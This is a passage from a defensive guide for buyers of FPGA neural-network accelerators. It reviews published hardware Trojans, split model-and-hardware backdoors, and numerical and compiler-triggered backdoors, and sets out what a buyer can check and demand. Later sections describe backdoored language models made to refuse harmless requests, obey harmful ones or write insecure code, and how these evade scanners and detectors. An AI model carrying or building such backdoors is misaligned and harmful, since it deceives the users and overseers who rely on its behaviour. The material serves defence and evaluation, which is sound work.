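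According to the paper's abstract, the Trojan increases the use of look-up tables, flip-flops and arithmetic blocks by less than 2.36%, but in the paper's table, one variant adds exactly 2.36% to the look-up tables and another adds 3.2% to the flip-flops. The added memory is a much bigger problem for the attacker. With the Trojan in LeNet's third convolutional layer, the design needs 162 memory blocks instead of 42, an increase of 285%. In LeNet-3D, a second network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, the same variant raises the count from 59 to 159, an increase of 169%.

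The abstract says that memory use rises in two of the five variants, without giving figures, and that savings in logic make up for it. This is true of the two largest memory increases, where the numbers of look-up tables and flip-flops fall sharply, but the Trojan in LeNet's second convolutional layer uses 26% more memory and slightly more logic.

The attacked layers with 120, 100 and 20 channels (separate feature maps) each needed as many additional memory blocks as they had channels, and a layer with 16 channels needed 11. A buyer who has estimated how much memory the network should take could notice an increase of that size. The other three variants add no memory and at most 1.93% more look-up tables, so normal memory use does not show that a design is free of Trojans. The LeNet figures are probably also estimates from the synthesis tool, because the clean LeNet alone takes 118,500 look-up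 tables and the chip that the paper names has only about 53,000.

In the *FeSHI* paper, Odetola and colleagues used a similar trigger with a cruder payload. When a rare value appears, the Trojan sets 90% of the layer's values to zero. It can monitor a whole layer, one channel or a single value. In the first layer of LeNet, sets of 200 images triggered the whole-layer version 10 to 20 times, the one-channel version 4 to 15 times and the single-value version 0 to 5 times. A test with 200 images can therefore miss the single-value version. If one image in a hundred triggers the Trojan, the buyer needs about 300 images for a 95% chance of including one that does. Odetola and colleagues suggest testing with unusual images that produce extreme values, but they also built a version that changes its trigger range from image to image, which makes such tests less reliable.

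The overhead figures need the same caution. The abstract says the attack uses up to 2% more look-up tables and less than 1% more resources overall, but in the paper's table every variant on LeNet adds at least 4.99% to the look-up tables, and the highest figure is 6.83%. The slowest variant takes 7.15% longer per image, which a buyer could measure if the contract fixed the exact number of clock cycles. Two entries for LeNet-3D are hard to reconcile with added circuitry, because the infected design has exactly the same logic counts and running time as the clean one.

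In *Novel Hardware Trojan Attack on Activation Parameters of FPGA-based DNN Accelerators*, Mukherjee and Chakraborty (2022) attacked the activation parameters in two FPGA accelerators. They describe their Trojan as independent of the network's detailed architecture, so withholding the architecture would give little protection against it.

*Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how a foundry can attack a layer without adding circuitry. Logic locking is a defence against piracy. The designer adds logic that makes the chip work correctly only with a secret key, and the foundry does not get the key, so it should not be able to sell working copies. In this attack, the foundry produces extra chips and activates them with a wrong key, chosen so that one neuron makes errors on images of a particular class. The foundry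 needs the locked netlist, which it can recover from the layout, and a working chip, which it can buy.

In a simulation of ResNeXt29, an image network running on CIFAR-10, the chosen key cut accuracy by 74 percentage points on average for the target class and by 1.7 for the other classes. The attack was much worse at producing a particular wrong answer. In a test on another network, it raised the probability of the chosen class by only 1.15 points on average.

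Such a chip has the same gates as the genuine design and differs only in its stored key, so even a perfect examination of its circuitry would find nothing. But the trigger is an entire class of images, which makes the attack easy to notice in use. With ten equally common classes, overall accuracy would drop by about 9 points, and a table of accuracy by class would show where the loss comes from. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger is not very stealthy. The risk is mainly to buyers who get finished accelerators from unofficial sellers, since that is how these chips would reach the market. It does not apply to a bitstream that the buyer loads onto an ordinary FPGA.

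### The final scores

In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) tamper with a design tool so that it adds a Trojan that changes a network's logits. No layers follow the logits, so the attacker does not have to work out how an error will spread through the network. The tool, FINN, is an open-source compiler that, like hls4ml, turns a quantised network into C++ and then into an FPGA design. The attacker can alter the FINN installation, for example as a rogue employee, but has neither the user's data nor the trained model. The altered compiler adds a few operations to the C++ code of the last layer and does not change the network's weights.

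The trigger counts images and activates the payload either on every fifth image or on every image from the fifth onward. The payload adds a large number to one class's score, subtracts a large number from it, or swaps the scores of two classes. The researchers built all six combinations of trigger and payload for two networks and ran them on an FPGA board. One network classifies MNIST digits, and the other, which has 12 layers, classifies CIFAR-10 photographs.

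| Change to the scores | When it acts | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean design) | – | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Raise one class | Every fifth image | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Raise one class | From the fifth image on | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swap two classes | Every fifth image | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swap two classes | From the fifth image on | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Lower one class | Every fifth image | 91.43% | 83.29% |
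| Lower one class | From the fifth image on | 84.33% | 78.84% |

An accuracy of 10.00% means that the circuit gives the same answer for every image and is right one time in ten, which any user would quickly notice. The mildest variants are more worrying for a buyer. Lowering the output for one class on every fifth image reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.90 points, which a buyer could mistake for a side effect of quantisation. Even when the payload stays on, lowering one class reduces overall accuracy by just 5.35 points, although the device should then almost never report that class. If the class represents a defect on a production line, the inspection system is useless for detecting it. Accuracy for each class would show the problem much more clearly than overall accuracy.

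A Trojan with its counter set to five would show up in any test that ran a few dozen images in a row and compared the answers with the original network's. FINN's own simulation checks a single input and starts afresh each time, so it missed the Trojan. Ahmed and colleagues chose five to make the experiment repeatable, but an attacker could use a much larger number. Their results therefore show how much damage the payload can do, but not how long such a Trojan would stay hidden from a careful buyer.

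The Trojan reduced throughput by at most 1.5% on CIFAR-10 and 3.5% on MNIST. It added up to 6.71% to the look-up tables and 7.49% to the flip-flops of the small MNIST design, and up to 2.50% and 3.98% in the larger one. Power would have been a misleading check, since the reported figure was slightly lower in ten of the twelve infected designs than in the clean one. This is probably because the tools lay out a circuit a little differently whenever anything in it changes.

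The Trojan is easiest to see in the C++ code. The last layer should only multiply, add and pass on its results, but the infected one also stores all the scores, counts images and changes a score before releasing it. In the netlist, an inspector could look for a register that keeps its value from one image to the next, which a feed-forward network does not need for its calculations. Some counters have a legitimate purpose, such as reporting how many images the device has processed, so the inspector would also need to check whether the counter can affect the scores.

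A payload at this stage can reduce the network's confidence without changing its answer. *Hardware Trojans for Confidence Reduction and Misclassifications on Neural Networks* (Grailoo, Leier and Pagliarini) covers both Trojans that do this and Trojans that cause errors. Lower confidence matters if the device passes doubtful cases to a person or ignores them. A buyer who receives only the predicted class, as in the running example, cannot see this change and would need the accelerator to output its logits as well.

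*Sequence Triggered Hardware Trojan in Neural Network Accelerator* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proposes a trigger that requires a sequence of events instead of a count. Random testing is very unlikely to set off the trigger if the sequence is long enough. If three consecutive images each had to belong to a different rare type, and each type made up one image in a hundred, a given run of three would match about once in a million. Odetola and colleagues point out that the attacker needs knowledge of the full network to design the sequence, and that without the first or last layer the sequence may never occur. The circuit must also store how far the sequence has progressed, which leaves the same kind of trace as a counter.

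### How small the tested networks are

Most of these experiments use LeNet or a similar network, hundreds of times smaller than ResNet-50, which is itself fairly ordinary. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* (2026), which presents six Trojans that alter parameters inside the chip, still uses LeNet-5. The FINN designs are also simple in that all their layers use binary numbers.

This is not a weakness for the buyer in the running example, because the tested designs closely resemble the one on order, but it makes the overhead percentages hard to apply to larger networks. A circuit that changes ten scores needs about the same number of gates whatever the network's size, so its share of the design shrinks as the design grows, as the two FINN designs show. But a Trojan that compares every value in a layer with a trigger range has more to compare when the layer is bigger, so it may need more gates in a large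 network.

The effect on the answers is also uncertain. Clements and Lao had to alter more neurons in the CIFAR-10 network than in the digit network, which suggests that harder tasks require larger changes. Xu and colleagues expect any single neuron to matter less in deeper networks, but they also note that one hardware neuron then computes many of the model's neurons, so a fault in it could have a larger effect. In their tests, the attack worked best on the largest of three networks. The smallest had more side effects, including a 22-point loss in a class the attacker had not targeted.

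A few studies go beyond toy networks. Hu and colleagues used full-sized ImageNet networks, though only in software. In *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerators*, Sun, Halak and Kazmierski examined three compact networks for embedded devices (MobileNet V2, ShuffleNet V2 and GhostNet) on images of traffic signs. They found that a Trojan does more harm in some of the accelerator's processing elements than in others. A buyer with limited time for inspection could start with the more vulnerable elements, but would first have to identify them in the particular design.

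There is even less hardware evidence for language models. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) describes a split backdoor whose hardware part adds only 4 look-up tables and 6 flip-flops. The researchers measured this overhead on an open-source design for a language model with about 260,000 parameters, while the models that companies deploy have billions. A processor for models of that size keeps its weights in external memory and runs many layers on the same arithmetic units, so a Trojan in those units would also need a way to identify which layer it is disturbing.

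## Altered parameters and backdoors split between model and hardware

An accelerator whose circuits work correctly will still give wrong answers if it runs the wrong weights. Someone can edit the weights in the model file, or build a chip that swaps a few weights during loading. A supplier can also make a small edit to the model that does nothing by itself and add a small circuit that reacts to it. File hashes, the usual way to check that nobody has altered a model, catch only some of these changes.

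### What a hash or signature proves

The simplest attack is to change the weights before delivery, and a few changes may be enough. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, Microsoft researchers demonstrated a "sleeper agent" attack on a language model by modifying a handful of dormant neurons.

A hash is a fixed-length number computed from a file. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash, and changing a single weight in the model gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the buyer hashes the model before sending it and the design house gets the same hash from its copy, the two copies are identical. A digital signature also shows who vouched for the file. The signer computes it from the hash and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can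 confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.

Neither a hash nor a signature shows that the file was clean to begin with. If a model provider plants a backdoor and then signs the model, the signature is still valid. Likewise, if the hash on a download page was computed from a backdoored file, that file will match it. The signature can still be useful in a dispute, because it makes it hard for the signer to deny having supplied that version.

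A hash also does not show that the accelerator uses the file. Quantising the weights and merging layers legitimately change the numbers, so a hash of the weights in the bitstream could not match that of the original model. The buyer can partly solve this by settling on the quantised network first, as a file of exact fixed-point numbers, and hashing that file. But a matching hash then shows only that the design house received the right file. To check whether the design contains those numbers, the buyer has to extract them from it, which is difficult if the tools have built them into the logic.

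After examining and accepting a bitstream, the buyer can use its hash to check that later copies are identical, but comparing hashes does not detect problems that the buyer missed in the examination.

Two machines can behave differently even when they load identical weights. *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a language model that researchers at the security company CertiK trained to behave differently on different hardware. They sent it the same greeting on an Apple computer and on a server with an Nvidia processor, using weight files with matching SHA-256 hashes. On the server, the model replied politely. On the Apple computer, it output a request to run a command, and the Calculator program opened. The weights exploited a tiny difference in how the two machines do arithmetic, and neither machine contained a Trojan.

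Because a hash doesn't show what the weights contain, the buyer has to check the weights themselves. A buyer who trained the network can compare them with the originals. A buyer who downloaded it has no clean version for comparison and may turn to a scanner, a program that looks for signs of a backdoor in a model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that scanning is difficult because backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, and a practical scanner has to work without prior information about the trigger or what the backdoor does. The company's researchers identified three signs that distinguish backdoored language models from clean ones. But a scanner can only find what is in the model file, and an attacker with access to the hardware can keep some or all of the backdoor outside that file.

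### Weights replaced inside the chip

Many accelerators are programmable and load their weights from memory each time they run a network. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023; revised version published 2024) showed that such a chip can replace a few weights as it loads them. The file in memory stays correct, so its hash matches, its signature is valid and a scanner finds nothing wrong with it.

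The attack has two stages, which different people can carry out. During design or manufacture, someone adds a Trojan with an empty store for replacement weights, without needing to know which network the chip will run. Later, someone with access to a device in use copies its network, works out which few weights to change to create a backdoor, and loads the new values into the store. From then on, the chip uses the replacements whenever it runs that network, and the Trojan does nothing when the chip runs any other.

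The researchers built this into the Xilinx DPU, a commercial accelerator block for FPGAs, and ran a network that recognises traffic signs. The backdoor made the network classify a stop sign as "right of way" if the image contained a certain mark. Replacing 30 weights made the backdoor work on 78.15% of the marked images, and with 40 or more the rate levelled off at about 83%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at around 94%, the same as for the quantised network without a backdoor.

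The 30 weights are a far smaller share of the network's parameters than the 0.069% the paper reports. That percentage matches the last layer, which has roughly 44,000 weights, but the whole network has millions. The mark is easier to notice than the weight changes because it covers 6.25% of the image. In software tests before quantisation, a mark of that size worked 90% of the time with seven changed weights, while a mark covering 1% of the image needed 617. The chip has to store every replacement weight, so a smaller mark requires a larger Trojan.

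An acceptance test would not find this Trojan either, because its store is still empty when the buyer receives the chip. But the attack is demanding, since someone has to corrupt the design and then gain access to the device in the field, for example in a car workshop or through a remote update. Warnecke and colleagues consider this realistic for states and multinational corporations. The design house in the running example would not need the second stage, because it knows the network from the start and could put the wrong weights directly into the bitstream.

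The buyer has a better chance of detecting the attack once the replacements are in place. Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing many of the device's outputs with those of the quantised network in software, though this would not reveal the trigger. They propose looking for wrong predictions, but comparing logits should be more sensitive. The replaced weights are used for every image, with or without the trigger, so they should also shift some scores on ordinary images, unless the values they multiply happen to be zero. The paper reports only accuracy and success rates, so it is not clear how large these shifts would be.

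The Trojan adds 0.24% to the circuit and no delay. The added circuitry would be larger on a custom chip. The researchers loaded the replacement weights by updating the FPGA's bitstream, but a custom chip cannot be rewired this way and would need an extra interface to load them. In a netlist, the Trojan would be recognizable by a second source of weights, a switch that can select it instead of the data from memory, and logic that controls the switch by comparing memory addresses with stored ones.

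Whether a buyer can look for this Trojan depends on the licence. The DPU's source code is public but encrypted. Warnecke and colleagues point out that the encryption standard has known weaknesses, so a capable attacker could decrypt the code, alter it and encrypt it again. An honest customer would normally not break the encryption, so it may hinder inspection more than tampering. Changing the order in which the weights reach the chip would stop the Trojan from finding its targets, but would not show the buyer that it exists.

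### How a split backdoor works

A split backdoor has one part in the model and another in the accelerator. The attacker edits the model so that a certain mark in an image drives one or a few neurons to an unusual value. This value has little effect on the later layers, so the edited model still classifies marked images correctly when the buyer runs it on a trusted computer. In the accelerator, a small circuit monitors those neurons and raises the score of a wrong class only when the model produces the unusual value.

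Hu-Fu, an attack from 2018, had already combined changes to the model and the hardware, using a physical wire to activate a hidden part of the network. HAMLOCK, the attack by Amgain and colleagues, needs no such wire and uses much less hardware. Recognising a mark in an image takes a lot of computation, but in HAMLOCK the network does this as part of its normal work, so the circuit only has to check a few bits. The Trojan that Clements and Lao described in 2018 had to compare many of a layer's values with stored ones.

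The design house in the running example could carry out the whole attack, since it receives the model and builds the circuit. The buyer could also have downloaded a model that already contained the edit. Amgain and colleagues tested one-neuron and three-neuron versions on four sets of images, using LeNet for handwritten digits and two larger networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, for the other three. The mark was a 3-by-3-pixel square. Success in this table means that a marked image received the class the attacker chose.

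| Images | Largest loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Success with one neuron | Success with three neurons | Success without the Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 1.0 | 100% | 96.8–97.0% | At most 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.8 | 100% | 93.6–96.0% | At most 0.6% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 2.8 | 100% | 93.0–97.0% | 0.1% |

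The accuracy losses come from the paper's detailed results and are slightly larger than those in its text (2.6 points for ImageNet, for example). Most could still be mistaken for quantisation losses.

Giving the supplier fewer sample images would not help much. The three-neuron version normally used 100 images to choose and adjust its neurons. With only five, it still succeeded 70% of the time on CIFAR-10, and with images from a single class its success rate stayed above 90%.

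A buyer who trained the network and can read the delivered weights is better able to detect tampering, but must compare those weights with the originals. Rounding normally moves a weight by no more than half a step of the new number format. The edit in the three-neuron version rescales the weights that feed the chosen neurons and can reverse their signs, which rounding does not do. Amgain and colleagues assume that a buyer who trained the network trusts it and does not inspect it again, and they consider it practically impossible to read the weights back from finished hardware. These assumptions fit a buyer who receives only a bitstream, but they need not hold for one who insists on source code and a readable table of weights.

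### What model scanners miss

Amgain and colleagues ran the edited models through several kinds of backdoor detector. Two of them, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, assess a model as a whole, and they flagged none of the HAMLOCK models in five trials. However, they also missed every model with DFBA, a recent conventional backdoor that lies entirely in the weights, so these results give a buyer little evidence about how well a split backdoor evades detection.

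Two other detectors, IBD-PSC and TED, give a more useful comparison. They look inside the model while it processes an image to detect whether the image contains a trigger. Their performance is measured by AUC, a score where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Both scored between 0.89 and 1 against DFBA, but between 0.47 and 0.51 against HAMLOCK. In one test, IBD-PSC flagged 26.6% of the images with a trigger and 27.5% of the clean ones. The first figure is higher than the 12.4% maximum given in the paper's text.

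The detectors had little to find in a HAMLOCK model because the circuit changes the classification. Neural Cleanse, for instance, searches for a small pattern that makes a model put many images into one class, and a HAMLOCK model doesn't need such a pattern. A better scanner of the same kind would have the same problem. A different scanner might look for the signal itself, a neuron that reacts strongly to something irrelevant to the task, but it would have to distinguish the edited neuron from harmless oddities in thousands of others.

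Testing the model and the circuit together avoids this problem in principle, because marked images then get wrong answers. Amgain and colleagues tried two detectors, STRIP and BBCal, which need only a device's inputs and outputs. Neither scored above 0.60 with the Trojan active. They did little better against DFBA, so the low scores reflect weak detectors at least as much as a strong attack.

Retraining the model on clean images removes some backdoors, but it did not remove this one. After retraining or pruning, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time in the one-neuron versions, while the three-neuron version's success rate fell as low as 89.5%, although the paper's text gives 100% for all settings. Retraining has no error to correct because the model already classifies marked images correctly in software.

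### How well the circuit hides

The HAMLOCK abstract calls its hardware Trojan undetectable, but Amgain and colleagues ran no hardware detection tests. They argue that random testing would almost never produce the rare signal, and that measuring power or similar side effects is difficult and often requires special sensors. These arguments are reasonable, but they are predictions that rest largely on the circuit's small size.

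The 0.01% overhead in the abstract is a best case, because the Trojan takes up a larger share of a smaller accelerator. The three-neuron version added at most 0.10% to the area. It added 0.01% to the power use of the large ResNet-18 accelerator but 3.39% to that of a very compact VGG-16 accelerator. All the figures are estimates from design software, since the researchers did not manufacture a chip. Whether a buyer could measure a 3.39% increase depends on how much power use varies between genuine chips.

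The circuit also works with 32-bit floating-point numbers, in which one group of bits gives the number's rough size. Small accelerators such as the one in the running example usually use fixed-point numbers. An attacker could probably monitor their top bits in much the same way, but the experiments do not cover this.

An inspector who can read the netlist can look for the shortcut that HAMLOCK needs from the monitored neurons to the output. A network like LeNet should have no such shortcut, because each layer passes its values only to the next. ResNet-18 has connections that skip layers by design, but these carry whole feature maps, while the Trojan's shortcut carries only the result of a comparison.

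### Split backdoors in language models

In November 2026, *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, by several of the same researchers, extended the attack to language models. Making one score too high is enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer, but a language model has to produce a whole sentence that fits the prompt. The researchers therefore put the unwanted response into the edited weights, in a form that ordinary prompts do not activate. When the circuit detects the trigger, it briefly supplies a rare pattern of internal values that causes the model to produce the response.

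HAMLOCK signals the trigger with a single very large value, which is easier for the circuit to recognise but also makes the edit easier for model scanners to find. The new version instead uses the order of a few internal values, none of which has to be unusual by itself, so a buyer should not rely on a search for extreme activations.

The main experiments used three models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In the refusal task, the trigger is meant to make the model answer "No." to a harmless request. This worked for 99.92% of the triggered prompts on Qwen2.5-3B and 99.67% on Llama-2-7B. The attack was less reliable at making these two models comply with harmful requests, succeeding about 82% of the time on each. It made answers about a chosen topic negative in 90.1% to 96.7% of cases.

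The trigger can also be a word that the model generates in its own answer. The circuit reacts to that word even if the prompt did not contain it, so screening prompts for triggers does not help. In the refusal task, this version succeeded 99.7% of the time on Qwen and 99.9% on Llama.

As a side effect, this version made the models refuse more ordinary prompts, which a buyer might notice. Qwen refused 17.4% of them with the Trojan active, compared with 10.4% without it. On Llama the increase was only about one point. A buyer who sent the same few hundred harmless prompts to the accelerator and to a trusted computer would have a fair chance of seeing the seven-point difference on Qwen.

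On trusted hardware, the edited models passed nearly every scan. Trigger in the Haystack, a recent scanner by Microsoft researchers, recovered the trigger in none of the tests. WeightWatch, which looks for activity along the directions in which someone has changed the weights, scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on the edited models, although it separated a conventional backdoor almost perfectly.

The results with the Trojan active only partly support the paper's claim that the attack evades all the tested defences without adaptation. The detector ConfGuard scored up to 0.84, although at its normal setting it caught only 11.1% of the triggered prompts in that test. Another detector, BEAT, looks for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. In its default setting, it caught 93% of the triggered prompts on Llama and 97% on Qwen, with 5% false alarms. Its detection rate fell to between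 5% and 12% only after the researchers adapted the attack to the detector by changing the timing of the response. More importantly for a buyer, these detectors began to find something once they examined the model and the accelerator together.

### Hardware checks on the language-model Trojan

The reported overhead of 4 look-up tables and 6 flip-flops is the increase over a clean version of the 260,000-parameter test design, which uses 232,998 look-up tables and 141,738 flip-flops. Estimated power rose by 0.07%.

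The Trojan must use more than four look-up tables, because it has to compare pairs of 32-bit numbers. Each pair has 64 bits, and a look-up table on this chip takes in at most six. The reported figure of four is probably a net result, with additions in some places and savings in others. The paper notes that the overhead can vary slightly between runs of the design software. Its percentages do not match its counts, though both show a tiny increase. The used share of the chip's look-up tables rises from 25.78% to 25.82%, which would be roughly 360 tables.

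According to the abstract, the attack evades inspection of the RTL, but there is less evidence for this than for its evasion of the model scanners. The main text explains why GNN4TJ, a program that learns to recognise Trojans from the structure of RTL code, should fail, but it reports no detection scores. The Trojan has no counter and few of the other features that GNN4TJ learned from known examples. The text similarly argues that methods that look for rarely active signals should miss the Trojan, because each of its comparisons is true for about half of all inputs and only the combination is rare.

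The remaining test was a random simulation with 50,000 to 100,000 inputs, in which the Trojan never activated, as expected for a trigger that is meant to be rare. An accelerator has no obvious need for logic that overwrites the model's internal values with constants, and the simulation does not show that an engineer reading the RTL would miss it.

### Backdoors that need no Trojan

Computers usually calculate with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds the result back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different chips add up the same numbers in different orders, so they can get slightly different results from the same network. *Hardware-Triggered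 Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the exact answer is 1, but one Nvidia processor returned 0.99999994 and another 0.99999905.

Such differences rarely change the model's answer, because the highest score usually exceeds the second highest by much more. An attacker can change that for a chosen image by adjusting the weights until its two highest scores are almost equal. The answer for that image then depends on which chip runs the model. The image contains no special mark, and the chips are as their maker intended.

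Möller and colleagues tried this with three image networks on five Nvidia set-ups. For one network, two of the set-ups gave results identical to the last bit, so the attack could not work between them. For all other pairs, it succeeded more than 94% of the time, and the altered networks typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. The method works on only a few images per network, with success staying above 50% for up to four chosen images and then falling. An attacker would also need to know the exact image the device will receive, or one very close to it.

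With language models, the effect need not depend on the input. In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) trained a model to amplify the numerical differences between platforms, which included Nvidia processors, Google TPUs and several general-purpose processors. The model was three times more likely to write code with security flaws on the target platform than elsewhere. A buyer who evaluated it on a different platform would have seen a largely normal model. The CertiK demonstration relies on a simpler difference. When the researchers doubled the tiny number 2^-130, the Apple computer returned zero, while the Nvidia processor returned the correct result.

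Software can cause similar differences on a single machine. To turn a model into fast code for a particular processor, a deep learning compiler merges and reorders calculations, much as hls4ml merges batch normalisation into the layer before it. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) used three ordinary, unaltered compilers and built models with a backdoor that worked only after compilation. Four backdoor detectors found nothing in the models before compilation. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, and the models' answers on clean inputs did not change.

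Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They had not tampered with the models, but for 31 of them they found inputs whose classification changed after compilation. If a buyer finds one image that is classified differently in software and on the accelerator, that is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of an attack.

None of these experiments used a custom accelerator, and the buyer in the running example can largely rule out this kind of backdoor. Fixed-point addition gives the same sum in any order as long as the circuit has enough bits for the intermediate results. If the quantised network is a file of exact fixed-point numbers and the circuit matches it bit for bit, there is no numerical difference to exploit.

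Quantisation remains a risk, because rounding the weights changes a network far more than reordering a sum does. Loose and colleagues cite earlier work on backdoors that appear only after quantisation. The buyer should therefore scan both the downloaded model and the quantised version that the accelerator will run.

Retraining offers some protection against the numerical attacks. In tests by Möller and colleagues, a single training step on clean images reduced the attacks' success rate to 5.98% for one network and below 0.4% for the other two. Retraining changes the weights, so it would have to happen before quantisation and hashing. It works only because these backdoors depend on an almost exact tie between two scores. HAMLOCK's signal doesn't depend on such a tie, and it survived much longer retraining.

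## What to require of the supplier before work starts

Most traces of these attacks, such as a counter that keeps running from one image to the next, are visible only in source code or a netlist. A supplier who has agreed to deliver only a bitstream doesn't owe the buyer either of these, and may later charge extra for them or refuse to provide them. Before signing the contract, the buyer therefore has to decide which checks to run and order the files those checks need.

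### Source code, an encrypted block or a bitstream

If the supplier delivers source code, the buyer can run every check. With only a bitstream, the buyer can examine just the device's behaviour and whatever an analyst can recover from the file, and Odetola and Hasan consider malicious additions especially hard to detect in that form. An encrypted block falls between the two, since it contains RTL or a netlist that design tools can open but the buyer cannot read. Speith, Schweins and colleagues explain in *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021) that the supplier can also restrict what a tool displays during simulation or synthesis.

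| Check | Source code | Encrypted block | Bitstream only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare final answers with the network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compare the values inside each layer | Yes, in simulation | Only the values that the supplier lets the tool show | Only the values that the circuit outputs |
| Search for hidden logic | Yes | Only if the search tool can open the block | Only after recovering a netlist |
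| Prove that no hidden behaviour exists | Yes | Only if the proof tool can open the block | Only after recovering a netlist |
| Build the final file in-house | Yes | Yes, with the block still unread | No |

An unencrypted netlist is a possible compromise if the supplier wants to keep its source private. A netlist is harder to read than source code, but some search methods start from one anyway. *Third-Party Hardware IP Assurance against Trojans through Supervised Learning and Post-processing* (Gaikwad, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) describes one such method for buyers who have only a general specification and no trusted reference.

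Gaikwad and colleagues also point out that measuring power or delay does not help such a buyer, because the untrusted supplier defines what is normal. A buyer who trained the network can use it to check the circuit's answers, but it doesn't show how much power or how many gates a clean circuit would need. An independent estimate of the circuit's size, made before the order, would provide at least a rough figure for comparison.

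Suppliers often object that source code is their main asset. Speith and colleagues argue that most protected blocks implement well-known interfaces or algorithms and give their owners little advantage over competitors. They add that some safety-critical and military buyers may need to inspect a block before using it. If the supplier still refuses, it might let an independent laboratory read the source under a confidentiality agreement. The laboratory would also have to build the bitstream, or the buyer would not know whether the device contains the design the laboratory read.

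### What IEEE 1735 encryption protects

Suppliers usually encrypt blocks using IEEE 1735, which all the major makers of chip design tools support. The supplier encrypts the block with a fresh session key, then encrypts that key separately for each tool that should be able to open the block, using a public key from that tool's maker. The tool contains the matching private key, which it uses to recover the session key and decrypt the block in memory.

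Chhotaray, Nahiyan and colleagues (2017), in *Standardizing Bad Cryptographic Practice*, found that mistakes in the IEEE P1735 standard's cryptography let them recover entire encrypted blocks. In some attacks, they worked out the encrypted text from a design tool's responses to altered files. CERT Coordination Center's *IEEE P1735 implementations may have weak cryptographic protections* (2017) lists seven vulnerabilities, two of which involve inserting Trojans into encrypted blocks.

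The standard recommends that every copy of a tool use the same private key and allows the maker to store it in the software, so better cryptography alone would not have been enough. Speith and colleagues extracted all 13 private keys from the tools of six vendors. Intel's and Cadence's tools took about an hour each, and the best-protected one, from Xilinx, took two weeks. With these keys they could decrypt a block, change it and encrypt it again. Most blocks are meant to open in several vendors' tools, so a single leaked key may be enough to do this. The vendors acknowledged the findings and had either improved their protection or were working on it.

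IEEE (2023) has since replaced the edition of the standard that the researchers attacked. IEEE's summary of the new edition does not mention the attacks, so a buyer should not assume that a block encrypted under it is safe from them. Some of the problem would remain in any edition, because a tool has to hold the decrypted block in memory while it works, and someone who controls the computer can read it there.

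The 2014 edition protects the access rights against alteration but not the block itself, so the buyer can ask the supplier to sign the encrypted file or send its hash by a separate route. Either would reveal a change made in transit, though not one made before encryption.

Encryption also causes practical problems. According to AMD's *Third Party Public Keys*, a supplier who wants a block to open in another company's tool must first get that company's public key. The buyer should therefore list every simulator, synthesis tool and checking program in the order. Keys can also change. In *ADS54J66*, a thread on Texas Instruments' support forum, a customer moving from a 2022 version of Xilinx's Vivado to version 2024.1 reports that an encrypted block no longer opens, apparently because of new keys. A buyer who accepts encrypted blocks needs the supplier to commit to encrypting them again if a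 key change stops them from opening.

### Building the final file in-house

A supplier could deliver clean source code along with a bitstream built from a different version. The simplest remedy is for the buyer to build a new bitstream from the delivered source and install that one. The supplier's bitstream is then only useful for comparison, and the two may differ for harmless reasons, such as a recorded build date or different placement of the gates.

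To build the design with its own tools, the buyer needs the supplier's build scripts, timing requirements, tool versions and settings, and every licensed block in a form those tools accept. It also needs tool licences and someone who can run the tools. A trial build early in the project is worthwhile because missing files are easier to obtain before the final payment.

The build should start from the earliest file available. If the design house generated its C++ with hls4ml or FINN, the buyer can install a clean copy of the same version, generate the C++ again from the quantised network, and compare the two results. This would expose an altered installation like the one in the FINN-Tro attack, because the infected C++ contains operations that a clean copy would not produce. The comparison would not reveal a change that the tool's maker had distributed to everyone, because both copies would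 include it.

Rebuilding also fails if the buyer's synthesis tool adds the Trojan. Checking signatures on the source does not help, because a corrupted tool can alter the design after the check. The buyer can reduce this risk by downloading the tools directly from their makers and running them on a computer the supplier has never had access to. A more expensive precaution is to check the resulting netlist against the RTL with a program from a different company.

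The last steps (placement, routing and writing the bitstream) are harder to check independently, because FPGA vendors rarely publish the bitstream format. The buyer usually has to trust the FPGA's maker for these steps. But the buyer already trusts that company to make the chip, so using its tools does not add another party to trust.

### Withholding information

Withholding the first and last layers from the supplier limits how precisely it can target an attack, but does not prevent one. For a small network on one chip, withholding them is worth the effort mainly if the network is a trade secret.

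Withholding the acceptance test images from the supplier costs much less. The supplier needs some images to confirm that its circuit works, but these can be a separate set. If it had the acceptance images, it could choose a trigger that none of them would set off. Without them it can only guess, though an extremely rare trigger would probably still go undetected.

The buyer can also withhold the final weights. It gives the supplier a network with the same layers and number formats but different weights, perhaps trained on public images, and loads the real weights later. The supplier then cannot calculate the values the real network will produce for a particular image, or edit the real model to create half of a split backdoor. It can still add a counter that corrupts the scores, or an empty store for replacement weights like the one in the attack by Warnecke and colleagues.

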